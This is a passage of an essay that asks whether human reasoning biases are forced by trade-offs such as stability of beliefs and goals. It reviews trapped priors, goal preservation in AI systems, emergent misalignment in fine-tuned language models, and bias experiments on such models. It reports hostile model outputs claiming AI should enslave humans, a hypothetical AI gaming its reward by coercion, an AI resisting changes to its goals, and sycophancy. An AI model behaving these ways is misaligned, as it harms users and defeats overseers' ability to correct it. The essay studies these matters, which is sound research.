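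People are sometimes stubborn in ways that a good learner doesn't need to be. The commuter is rigid after 100 drives because she has 100 drives' worth of evidence, but the students in Ross and colleagues' suicide-note experiment kept a belief that rested on a single false score. A learner protecting well-supported knowledge would have given up that belief first.

The conflict between plasticity and stability is a real trade-off, and it can explain why a mind should be slow to change. But it can't by itself explain why a mind ignores good evidence or revises its beliefs in the wrong direction, so it explains less about human bias than Kruel needs.

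### Beliefs that evidence can't reach

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how resistance to change goes too far in a *trapped prior*, a prior belief so strong that ordinary evidence no longer corrects it. His main example is a person with a phobia of dogs. When she meets a friendly dog, she finds the meeting terrifying because she expects dogs to be terrifying. She then remembers it as another frightening encounter.

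A strong prior is often reasonable. If a friend in California says she saw a coyote on the way to work, we should probably believe her, but if she says she saw a polar bear, we should suspect a joke. If she then produced photographs, tracks and fur, a good reasoner would eventually believe her. Alexander's earlier post, *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), argues that it helps to think of confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and ask when it fails.

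Expecting to be frightened is not enough to trap a belief. Suppose what she feels, $o$, is a mixture of what she expected, $E$, and what the dog is really like, $S$:

$$o=\omega E+(1-\omega)S$$

If she updates her expectation in the same way as the commuter, it changes by

$$a\,(o-E)=a\,(1-\omega)(S-E)$$

Her expectation still moves towards the truth, but more slowly. If she expects a fear of 9 out of 10, the dog warrants 1, and $\omega$ is 0.9, she will feel 8.2, which is less than she expected. The weighting alone would keep her belief completely stuck only if $\omega$ were 1, so that the dog made no difference at all. At any lower value, something else has to go wrong to trap the belief.

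One possibility is that she records a verdict instead of a probability. Let 99 of the last 100 dogs she met have seemed dangerous to her. A new dog wags its tail, which she thinks is 20 times as likely from a safe dog as from a dangerous one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that this dog is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+20\times0.01}\approx 0.83$$

She is right to be careful, given what she believes. But if she records the dog as dangerous, her tally becomes 100 out of 101, and her estimate that a dog is dangerous rises from 99% to 99.01%. If she counted it as 0.83 of a dangerous dog instead, her estimate would fall to 98.8%. After ten such dogs, the first method gives 99.1% and the second about 96.6%. The first method uses her prior to interpret the dog and then counts that interpretation as new evidence for the prior.

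She would still classify a dog as safe if its behaviour were 200 times as likely from a safe dog as from a dangerous one. A hundred moderately friendly dogs, met one at a time, would never have that effect. This may be one reason therapists often treat phobias gradually, starting with something like a puppy in a cage. If she thought a caged puppy had only a 60% chance of being dangerous, the same wagging tail would reduce that chance to about 7%, and she would remember the puppy as a safe dog.

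Political beliefs may become trapped in a similar way. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of about equal quality with opposite conclusions. Each side thought the study supporting its own view was better, and afterwards both sides said they were more certain. It can be reasonable to doubt a study because it contradicts a lot of other evidence, but its supposed weakness shouldn't then count as further evidence for the original belief.

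*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* defends a milder version of this habit. When a result is unclear, using prior beliefs to interpret it can improve learning, much as a statistician fills in a missing figure with a good guess. This works if the learner remembers that her interpretation was a guess. If she later treats it as something she observed, she makes the same mistake as the woman with the phobia.

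In the closest experimental test of a trapped prior, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026, *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*) applied heat to people's forearms at 48, 49 or 50°C. Before each trial, people saw ten dots that supposedly showed how painful earlier participants had found the same heat. The dots were actually random and unrelated to the temperature. The researchers also ran similar tasks in which people judged another person's pain or their own mental effort, with 111 participants in all.

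People reported more pain after seeing high ratings, even at the same temperature. The effect weakened modestly over three days but was still substantial after up to 72 trials. In the best-fitting model, expectations contributed only about 21% of the reported pain, and the heat contributed the rest. By the equation above, this mixture would slow learning by about a fifth, which is far too little to sustain a false belief for so long.

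In the model, people also learned more when their experience agreed with the dots than when it didn't. This is the same asymmetry that sometimes helped the learners choosing between slot machines. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain that the effect of expectations on experience can only delay correction by itself, but can prevent it when combined with biased learning. The dots' effect might still have disappeared with more trials, and people had some reason to keep trusting what they thought were honest ratings. Most of them also responded to the evidence, since hotter stimuli hurt more whatever the dots showed.

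A designed mind could have a trapped prior too, if it stored its own conclusions and later learned from them as if they were observations. Its makers could prevent this by having it record how likely each conclusion was and which evidence it came from, so that it never counted the same evidence twice. This record would take some memory, but it would not make the machine any quicker to mistake noise for a real change. The machine could still be as slow as the commuter to change a well-supported belief, as long as each piece of contrary evidence, such as a friendly dog, weakened the belief a little.

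## Whether stable goals require resistance to reasoning

People want their beliefs to change when the evidence does, but they often hope that their aims will be harder to move. A recovering alcoholic doesn't want a clever friend to be able to argue him back into the bar. If the same stubbornness protects both aims and beliefs, some errors might be the price of keeping one's aims. Kruel included goal-stability in his trade-off without arguing for it. The missing argument could go like this:

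1. A mind learns its beliefs and its wants with the same machinery.
2. Changing a belief can therefore shift a want, even if the new belief gives no reason to want anything different.
3. A brake on change protects the wants but also preserves some errors.
4. A mind that revised itself freely would risk losing its aims.

Unlike the shift in the second step, an ordinary change of plan leaves the goal the same. A runner who takes up swimming to save his knees has a new belief and a new habit, but he still wants to be healthy.

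### How a new belief could move an old aim

The two-weight network that illustrated catastrophic forgetting can also illustrate this danger. Suppose its output for the input (1, 0) measures the strength of its goal of keeping promises, and the input (0.6, 0.8) is a factual question. Correcting the factual answer from 0.6 to 0 reduced the other output from 1 to 0.64, so the goal would be 36% weaker even though the network had learned nothing about promises.

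More generally, let $g$ and $b$ be the inputs for the aim and the belief, each of length 1, and let $c=g\cdot b$ measure how much they overlap. A training step that changes the belief by $s$ changes the aim by

$$\Delta_{\text{aim}}=c\,s$$

If $c$ is 0.1, correcting a belief by one unit moves the aim by a tenth of a unit. After 100 such corrections in random directions, the aim will typically have drifted by about $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ unit. If all 100 corrections push it the same way, it will have moved 10 units.

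Slower learning doesn't solve the problem. Halving the learning rate halves the damage each step does to the aim, but the network takes about twice as many steps to correct the belief, so the total damage is about the same. Slower learning protects the aim only by leaving the belief partly wrong, which is the trade-off the argument depends on.

A selective brake works better. If engineers remove the part of each step that would move the aim, the belief changes by

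$$s\,(1-c^2)$$

and the aim stays where it was. When $c$ is 0.1, this slows learning by 1%. When $c$ is 0.9, it slows learning by 81%, and when $c$ is 1, the network can't correct the belief at all without changing the aim. In the two-weight example, the selective brake leads to the weights that get both answers right.

Correcting a belief can make an aim drift when the two share machinery, but a mind has to keep the error only when they overlap almost completely. In other cases, preventing the drift requires knowing which direction in the network represents the aim, which is easy with two weights and much harder with billions.

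### Blind spots that protect people

Some people seem to be safer because they don't connect their beliefs. In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), a LessWrong post, Phil Goetz observes that adult converts to a religion are generally more zealous than people who grew up with it. Lifelong believers learn to keep its inconvenient commands apart from the rest of their lives, explain them away or forget them. Goetz remembers missionaries describing new converts who had just read the Bible for the first time. Some would not let women teach them, and others decided that everyone in the village had to confess all their sins against one another.

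Goetz thinks cultures develop blind spots that stop people from acting on dangerous ideas. Reasoning can remove the blind spot and leave the idea in place. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) restates the danger in terms of logic. If someone believes P and then works out that P implies Q, she has to believe Q too. If P was a bad idea that she had never acted on, better reasoning has made her worse off.

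She could also take the absurdity of Q as evidence that P is false. The danger is therefore greatest for someone who has learned to draw conclusions but not to question the premises behind them. Such a person has reason to be careful, but the danger doesn't justify giving up on learning to reason better.

The first commenter on Goetz's post pointed out that converts are not a random sample. Changing religion as an adult is a radical step, so people who take it probably had more zeal to begin with. The same problem affects Goetz's claim that Western education makes some Muslims more dangerous by teaching them to apply their beliefs consistently. He cites a study in which over half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended a Western college. But people who go abroad to study may also differ from their neighbours in wealth, isolation and the people they meet.

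In one of Goetz's own examples, Americans professed that all people were equal while they kept slaves and denied women the vote. The people who finally connected the principle with the practice were right to do so. Compartmentalization had kept American conduct stable, but it would have done so whether the conduct was good or terrible.

### When to ignore a convincing argument

Scott Alexander makes a related case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he presented as another way of looking at compartmentalization. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist ancient history and found it obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right too, and so did the replies to them. He eventually noticed that other cranks were just as persuasive but contradicted one another, so he decided to trust professors of archaeology and ignore further arguments, however good they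 sounded.

Bayes' theorem supports him. The odds that a claim is true should change by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{argument convinces me}\mid\text{claim is true})}{P(\text{argument convinces me}\mid\text{claim is false})}$$

Suppose a strange theory has a 1% chance of being true. A reader who would accept 90% of arguments for it, whether it was true or false, should still put the probability at 1% after accepting one. An expert who would accept 90% of arguments for true theories but only 3% of those for false ones is 30 times as likely to be convinced if the theory is true. If an argument convinces her, she should raise the probability to about 23%.

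By the standard of probability theory, a reader who keeps his view when he can't judge the arguments against it well isn't biased, though he may look closed-minded. He would be biased if he ignored arguments on subjects he could judge well. The better a designed mind was at finding flaws in arguments, the less it would need to resist them.

Alexander admits that if everyone followed his rule, nobody would discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He thinks only people who never learn to distrust arguments can do that, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy.

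Doctors have a partial solution. Many new medical studies are wrong, so a sensible doctor waits for other people to repeat the work and for institutions to review it before she changes her treatments. Meanwhile she can think that a new drug probably works without prescribing it. Like McKay and Efferson's film star, she can separate what she believes from how sure she must be before she acts. A machine could protect its conduct in the same way, by considering an argument freely but checking it for longer before doing anything drastic or irreversible.

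### Wants that distort beliefs

If beliefs and wants share mechanisms, wants should also be able to distort beliefs. Alexander proposes something like this in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Reinforcement learning means repeating what turned out better than expected and avoiding what turned out worse. Someone who goes to lion country and gets mauled should become less inclined to go there. But if his visual system learned in the same way, it would learn not to recognize lions, because seeing one is unpleasant.

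Alexander therefore suggests that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but not the parts that perceive. Some tasks involve both. Opening a letter from the tax office is an action whose purpose is to find something out. After an unpleasant letter, a person can learn to leave the next one unopened, but if he did see the figure, he would read it correctly however unpleasant it was. Politics is similar, because people choose which sources to check and how much attention to give each.

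In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objects that Alexander has misunderstood reinforcement learning. A good learner compares the actions available in its current situation. When there is a lion, running away is better than standing still, so reward should favour accurate perception. On this view, people avoid tax letters because the pain of opening one outweighs the benefit they expect, and the fault is in the reward.

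Alexander answers with the example of an investor who checks the price of bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow pleases him and a red one upsets him, and nothing later depends on his reading the arrow correctly. Yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. This is a good reason to think something protects perception from reward. Alexander concedes that reward might still shape vision in a general way, if any change that made the investor see red arrows as green would also damage the rest of his vision.

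His account also covers cases that Trivers's theory of self-deception does not. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone playing a computer game at 10 pm who persuades himself that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. He has nobody else to convince, but he gets a reward for continuing to play.

If Alexander is right, motivated reasoning comes from machinery shared by reward and knowledge learning, but it doesn't protect anything the person wants to keep. One of his readers calls separate learners for reward and knowledge "the elegant solution". Designers won't get that separation automatically, since *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning induced motivated reasoning in language models.

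### Guarding goals by reasoning well

A mind might protect its goals without any resistance to reasoning. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will usually try to keep its goals because it judges every proposed change by the goals it has now. If its utility function is $U$ and someone offers to replace it with $U'$, it should accept only if

$$E[U\mid\text{adopt }U']>E[U\mid\text{keep }U]$$

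A system that aims at $U$ will rarely have reason to switch to a different goal $U'$, because it would then usually do less to achieve $U$. Omohundro allows for exceptions. For example, a system that others could inspect might gain by making itself really want to keep its promises, since others would then be more willing to trade with it.

Omohundro's argument counts against Kruel's. Suppose someone offers the leader of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is. He refuses because he foresees that he would abandon the campaign. A worse reasoner would be more likely to take the drug. Good reasoning protects him from every change except those he doesn't see coming, such as a slow drift in what he cares about.

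In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that a system with one permanent goal in charge of everything would defend it, but questions whether a capable mind would have such a goal. People became far more capable than other apes without one. Some give up meat because they have come to care about animals, or devote their lives to a branch of mathematics they had never heard of as children. Some have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value.

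*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* replies that training would produce a single goal, because any other goal would sometimes distract the system and lower its score. Training would weaken each distraction in proportion to how much it lowered the score. But this applies only to distractions that lower the score during training. An accountant can love opera for thirty years without her employer minding, as long as her accounts are right. One reader of nostalgebraist's post expects learning systems to have a range of goals that depend on the situation and change as the systems meet new situations.

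Hunger is much more stable than most human goals. A person can decide to fast for a week, but he can't reason himself out of being hungry. His conclusions have little effect on hunger, so it stays stable even if he reasons well.

The need to keep motives tied to reproduction may also have limited how intelligent people became. Cleverer ancestors might have found more ways to satisfy their drives without leaving descendants, or have talked themselves into other aims. Selection would then have favoured intelligence only until it began to undermine reproduction. Contraception fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that evolution has had little time to respond. Brains also use a lot of energy, which might have limited intelligence before motives did. Testing this would require evidence that cleverer people in ancestral conditions had fewer children because their motives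 had changed. Even if the hypothesis were true, an engineer who could protect a machine's motives separately would not face the same limit.

### Updating desires too little or too much

Steven Byrnes examines that possibility in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a hypothetical AI that learns in roughly the way he thinks brains do, through two processes. One builds a model of the world. If someone tells you the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your model changes but your desires don't. The other adjusts desires according to reward, so a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again.

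Byrnes thus denies that the argument's first step holds for his kind of AI. He expects beliefs and desires to be separate but connected learned structures. He notes that John Wentworth, another researcher, expects a single structure that contains both. Their disagreement is about a design that nobody has built yet.

The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires will match its reward. This is dangerous because no one knows how to write a reward that matches what people want. If the AI is rewarded when humans give it good reviews, it might kidnap their families to force them to. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. An obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the AI's desires at some point while letting it keep learning about the world.

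Stopping has its own dangers. The AI will keep whatever desires it had at the time, which may depend on accidents of its training. Byrnes calls this a minor problem and worries more that the concepts in a desire will keep changing after the desire itself is fixed. Suppose a girl decides to devote her life to protecting fish, and then learns that whales are not fish. Nobody has changed her desire, but she now has to decide whether it covers whales. An AI that wanted "human flourishing", whose position Byrnes compares to building on shifting sand, would face much harder cases as it learned more.

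A person in a strange situation can keep asking how she feels about it, but Byrnes doubts that an AI without human social instincts could do the same. One reader replied that language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing. Byrnes answered that today's models are basically fine because they learn by imitating people, but he expects later AIs to rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, if they use imitation at all.

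The AI might also stop the process itself, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start to want them. He calls goal protection a very strong default but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires and think of themselves as older and wiser. Protecting a desire is good if further training would corrupt it, but bad if the training would correct it.

Byrnes thinks human compassion relies on selectively pausing learning. In his account, people learn to recognize suffering when others are physically present, and this learning pauses when they are alone. They can therefore feel for someone far away without gradually learning that harming absent people has no unpleasant consequences. A trapped prior such as a phobia may come from a similar pause, which would make it a failure of a useful mechanism. This is the best support in Byrnes's analysis for the idea that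 pausing learning can protect motives while causing some errors, but it is still a hypothesis about the brain.

### What retraining does to a language model

Language models use many of the same weights for facts, skills and conduct, so training that changes one of these could easily change another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply had a security flaw that it didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

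The same insecure code had no such effect when the users in the examples said they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code. Training on secure code didn't make the model hostile either.

These comparisons help test the argument from shared machinery. A narrow lesson can change a model's general conduct, but thousands of other lessons did not, so learning doesn't always put aims at risk. Betley and colleagues also changed the model's behavior rather than its beliefs about the world. A closer test would be to teach a model thousands of surprising but true facts and check whether its conduct changed. Even then, hostile answers would be only indirect evidence of the model's aims, if it has any.

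Later experiments showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. In some of their models, up to 40% of answers were misaligned. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the network that they associated with a "toxic persona". They could largely reverse the effect by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

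Soligo, Turner and colleagues also taught a model to give bad medical advice without becoming hostile in general, by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. But the model learned general hostility more easily than the narrow behavior, and the general hostility was also more stable. Engineers who want to confine a change to one subject may therefore have to work against what training would otherwise do.

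Models can also revert towards their earlier training. Jiaming Ji and colleagues saved copies of models at successive stages of the training that follows *pre-training* (learning to predict a huge amount of text), and found it easier to train a later copy to behave like an earlier one than the reverse. They also trained models to write favourable film reviews or give safe answers, then trained them on a smaller number of examples of the opposite. Models that had received more of the first training scored better before the second training but worse after it. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

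Ji and colleagues compare the two stages of training to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring more. Pre-training acts as the stiff spring because it uses far more text, so further training mainly disturbs what the model learned after pre-training.

This slows change without the model having to reason about its goals. But it best protects what the model learned from the most data. Engineers usually teach a model how to behave near the end of training, with relatively few examples, so this effect protects that behaviour least.

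### Keeping goals apart from beliefs

AlphaZero could keep its goal without resisting learning because the goal was completely separate from what it learned. The rules of chess determined who had won, and training could not change them. As the program played, it revised how it evaluated almost every kind of position, but what counted as a win stayed the same.

Programmers could do this because they can define checkmate without using anything the program has to learn, but they can't define honesty or a good life that way. A machine with aims like these has to learn the concepts in them, and better knowledge may change what those concepts cover. This is a drawback of generality, because a mind that has to act well in every part of life needs aims that depend on what it knows about life.

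For simpler aims, separation may cost very little. If a network has $d$ weights and engineers protect $k$ independent directions, they remove on average a share

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

of the squared length of a random training step. Protecting 10 directions out of 1,000 removes 1%, while protecting 900 removes 90%. Real lessons aren't random, and those about people would probably overlap more with an aim such as kindness than lessons about chemistry would.

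Byrnes expects that pausing changes in an AI's desires would reduce its abilities "to some extent". A mind can use new knowledge in its plans without acquiring new desires, but it learns habits partly by coming to want each step. He suggests letting these everyday desires change while keeping them too weak to outweigh the protected ones. The AI might then be a little slower at routine tasks, but it wouldn't have to believe anything false.

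Even a mind that couldn't separate its goals from its beliefs would need to resist only the beliefs that threatened its goals. That might explain why someone refuses to follow an argument that would upend his life, but it doesn't explain base-rate neglect. A doctor who corrects her estimate of a patient's chance of having a disease from 95% to 2% will still want to cure her patients.

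## Whether language models share human reasoning errors

Researchers can test some of these ideas by giving language models the same problems that psychologists give to students. But models learn from human writing, so an error they share with people may simply be copied from that writing.

### Famous puzzles and new ones

Early results were mixed. In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found several human-like errors. The same year, Hagendorff and colleagues found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) treats this decline as an early sign that training a model to suit human preferences changes its biases.

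A language model may do well on a famous reasoning problem because its training data included the answer. In one such problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

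In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) gave a language model the Linda problem 100 times with Linda's name changed, and it never made the error. They then had a separate copy of the model invent a person's name, job and hobby and write a paragraph about the hobby. When they asked whether the paragraph's author was more likely to have the job, or to have both the job and the hobby, the model wrongly chose the second option in 73% of trials. When they asked which kind of person was more likely to have written the paragraph, it made the same mistake in 96% of trials. It corrected itself once they reminded it that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one.

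The model could apply the rule but often didn't on unfamiliar material. Tests that use only well-known problems will make models look less biased than they are.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were generally less biased than smaller ones. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason step by step before answering, were less biased than other models of similar size. Most models showed fairly little confirmation bias or availability bias. They did worse on representativeness and on framing (choosing differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses).

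Kraishan tested the effect of reasoning more directly on seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model made 30 management decisions. Every decision came in two versions that were supposed to differ only in something irrelevant, such as a number that could act as an anchor. The bias score was

$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

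where $\mu_T$ is the average option chosen with the irrelevant feature, $\mu_C$ is the average without it, and $n$ is the number of options. The sign $k$ makes the score positive when a model moves in the same direction as people.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 |
| Availability | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of what it has already cost) | −0.070 |
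| Confirmation bias | −0.139 |
| Framing | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | −0.586 |

On an 11-option scale, the anchoring score would mean that answers shifted about 1.6 options towards the anchor. With just five decisions per bias, only the anchoring and framing scores differed reliably from zero.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their ordinary counterparts, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. But none reasoned for very long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) whatever limit Kraishan set, Claude averaged at most 620, and DeepSeek-R1 about 1,600. Much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

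The negative scores are hard to interpret. Kraishan assumes that both versions of a decision deserve the same answer, so any shift is a fault. But Kraishan also suggests that always choosing the option with the higher expected value would produce the shift on loss aversion. Someone following that rule would give the same answer to two versions that contained the same information. If the suggestion is right, the versions in some of these pairs contain different information and deserve different answers, and the models may have been reasoning correctly.

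### Correct sums and wrong decisions

A newspaper seller has to order papers before he knows how many people will want one. If each paper sells for $r$ and costs him $c$, and unsold papers are worthless, he makes the most money on average by ordering the quantity $q$ for which

$$P(\text{demand}\le q)=\frac{r-c}{r}$$

Suppose a newspaper seller charges £1 a paper, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He should order 80 papers if they cost him 20p each and 20 if they cost him 80p. People tend to order too few when the profit on each sale is high and too many when it is low.

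Chen Zhi and two colleagues gave this problem to LLaMA-8B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for 15 rounds. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* reports that all three made the human error, and GPT-4 did worst. When profits were low, it over-ordered by 70% more than people did. It often calculated the best quantity correctly, then changed it to "manage risk", even in a version where every order was sure to make a profit. GPT-4o followed simple formulas more consistently, and LLaMA-8B was erratic. Three models are too few to show that more capable ones are generally more biased, but Chen says biases persist in newer models, sometimes for different reasons.

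High scores in mathematics don't show that a model will make unbiased decisions. GPT-4 could do the calculation but didn't act on the result. Similarly, the subjects who ignored the share of engineers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment knew how to use a base rate.

The sequence of the information affected the models too. They stayed close to the conditions they saw first but overreacted to the latest round. When demand was most volatile, they kept changing their orders in response to the last result, which people did less than 40% of the time.

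### Warning a model about an error

Scientists often report a *p-value*, which is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one they found if there were really no difference. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. Many then treat a p-value just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as proof that there is none.

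McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether 12 models wrongly change their answers when a p-value crosses 0.05. They described an experiment in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and asked which drug would give a new patient the better chance of recovery. If there is no earlier reason to favour either drug, the probability that A is better is roughly $1-p/2$, where $p$ is the p-value. That is 97.55% when $p$ is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051, so the answer should hardly ever change between the two. Yet the models almost always chose drug A at 0.049 and very rarely at 0.051, according to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025).

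In another question, models only had to say which of two groups of cancer patients had lived longer on average, given averages of 8.2 and 7.5 months and a p-value. The p-value was irrelevant, but it still affected some models' answers.

McShane and colleagues then added a warning from the American Statistical Association against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value crosses a threshold. The warning didn't help and may have made things worse. Claude 3 Haiku had done well on the drug question without the warning, but with it, the model's answers changed when the p-value crossed 0.05. McShane and colleagues suggest that the warning may draw a model's attention to the threshold.

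Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. The 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, from Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro, and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. McShane and colleagues later added o3-mini, a reasoning model, which also changed its answers at 0.05. On the question about cancer patients, it did worse than every other OpenAI model they tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

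More specific instructions worked better. Models did better on the cancer question when each option began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", although the same words had made little difference to human researchers. In Chen's experiment, giving models the formula for the best order also improved their decisions. In Kraishan's experiment, telling models to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about a tenth on average, which could have been due to chance. So models, like the people who watched Morewedge's training videos, seem to need more than a description of the error.

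### Too sure, and too easily talked out of it

Models are often overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that all five models studied overestimated the chance that their answers were right, by between 20% and 60%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 debates and privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Both sides tended to expect to win, although at most one could.

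Language models are occasionally underconfident. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were mostly overconfident, but that Claude Sonnet was underconfident when it predicted its own results. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as too cautious in its forecasts.

People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although the models' confidence depended less on difficulty than people's does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the simplest explanation is statistical, so the models may not have copied the pattern from people. Suppose a student can't tell easy questions from hard ones and says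 "80% sure" every time. He will be underconfident about questions he gets right 95% of the time and overconfident about those he gets right 60% of the time. Any mind with an imperfect sense of difficulty would show some of this pattern.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model responds to disagreement. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right, and let it choose again. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree. They could also hide Gemma's first answer from it, which nobody can do with a person.

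The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident, although that answer added no information about the city.

Yet it gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should become

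$$\frac{0.75\times0.30}{0.75\times0.30+0.25\times0.70}\approx 0.56$$

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the theorem required. A fall of that size would leave this model only 27% sure, and it would switch. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, Gemma gave up its answer more often than not unless it had started out at least 77% sure.

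Advice that agreed with the model had about the effect it should have. This is the reverse of the bias in the slot-machine experiments, where people learned more from results that confirmed their choices.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck with answers it could see, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence. The effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar effect in six newer open-weight models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate.

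### Three possible causes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, gives three causes of bias in language models. The models learn from text that contains human errors. Their makers then train them further on the judgements of human raters, who are also biased. Some errors may also come from the way the models process text.

Training on human approval can also cause *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model can earn better ratings by agreeing even when they are wrong.

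The causes predict different results in four kinds of test:

| Test | If the cause is human text | If the cause is approval training | If the cause is the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the model before further training | The error is already there. | The error is absent or weaker. | The error is already there. |
| Use invented content | The error remains if the model learned a habit, but not if it memorized an answer. | The error remains. | The error remains. |
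| Train the same design without human text or raters | The error disappears. | The error disappears. | The error remains. |
| Train a different design on the same text and ratings | The error remains. | The error remains. | The error may disappear. |

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a version of the first test, which measured many biases in each model and checked which models had similar patterns. The patterns depended mainly on pre-training and much less on later training or chance. This is evidence against approval training being the main source of most biases. It doesn't show whether the biases come from human text or from the model's design, because both have shaped the model by the end of pre-training.

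Overconfidence may be different, because at least part of it comes from further training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this training made models' confidence less accurate.

The best evidence that language models imitate human errors is that they treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 very differently. Scientists chose the 0.05 threshold by convention, and a shortage of memory or computing power would not lead a machine to it. GPT-4o even mentioned statistical significance when McShane and colleagues left the p-value out. Human raters may have reinforced the mistake, but the threshold must have come from people.

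Sycophancy might explain why models give in to criticism. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes six models that diagnosed simulated patients, some of whom had already misdiagnosed themselves. If the models' mistakes had been random, a third would have matched the patient's, but 81.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and 46.7% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The patient's opinion reduced accuracy by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only 7 to 9 for the stronger models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

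This doesn't prove that approval training was responsible. A patient's opinion is some evidence about her illness, and people in ordinary text often defer to one another. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a sycophantic model would overweight both advice that agrees with it and advice that doesn't, while theirs overreacted only to disagreement. They suggest repeating the experiment on models not trained on human feedback, which would be a much better test.

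Kumaran and colleagues made up 400 cities and gave the model their latitudes, so it couldn't have memorized the answers beforehand. It still changed its answers less often when it could see them (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%). However, it could have learned from human writing that speakers usually stand by what they have said.

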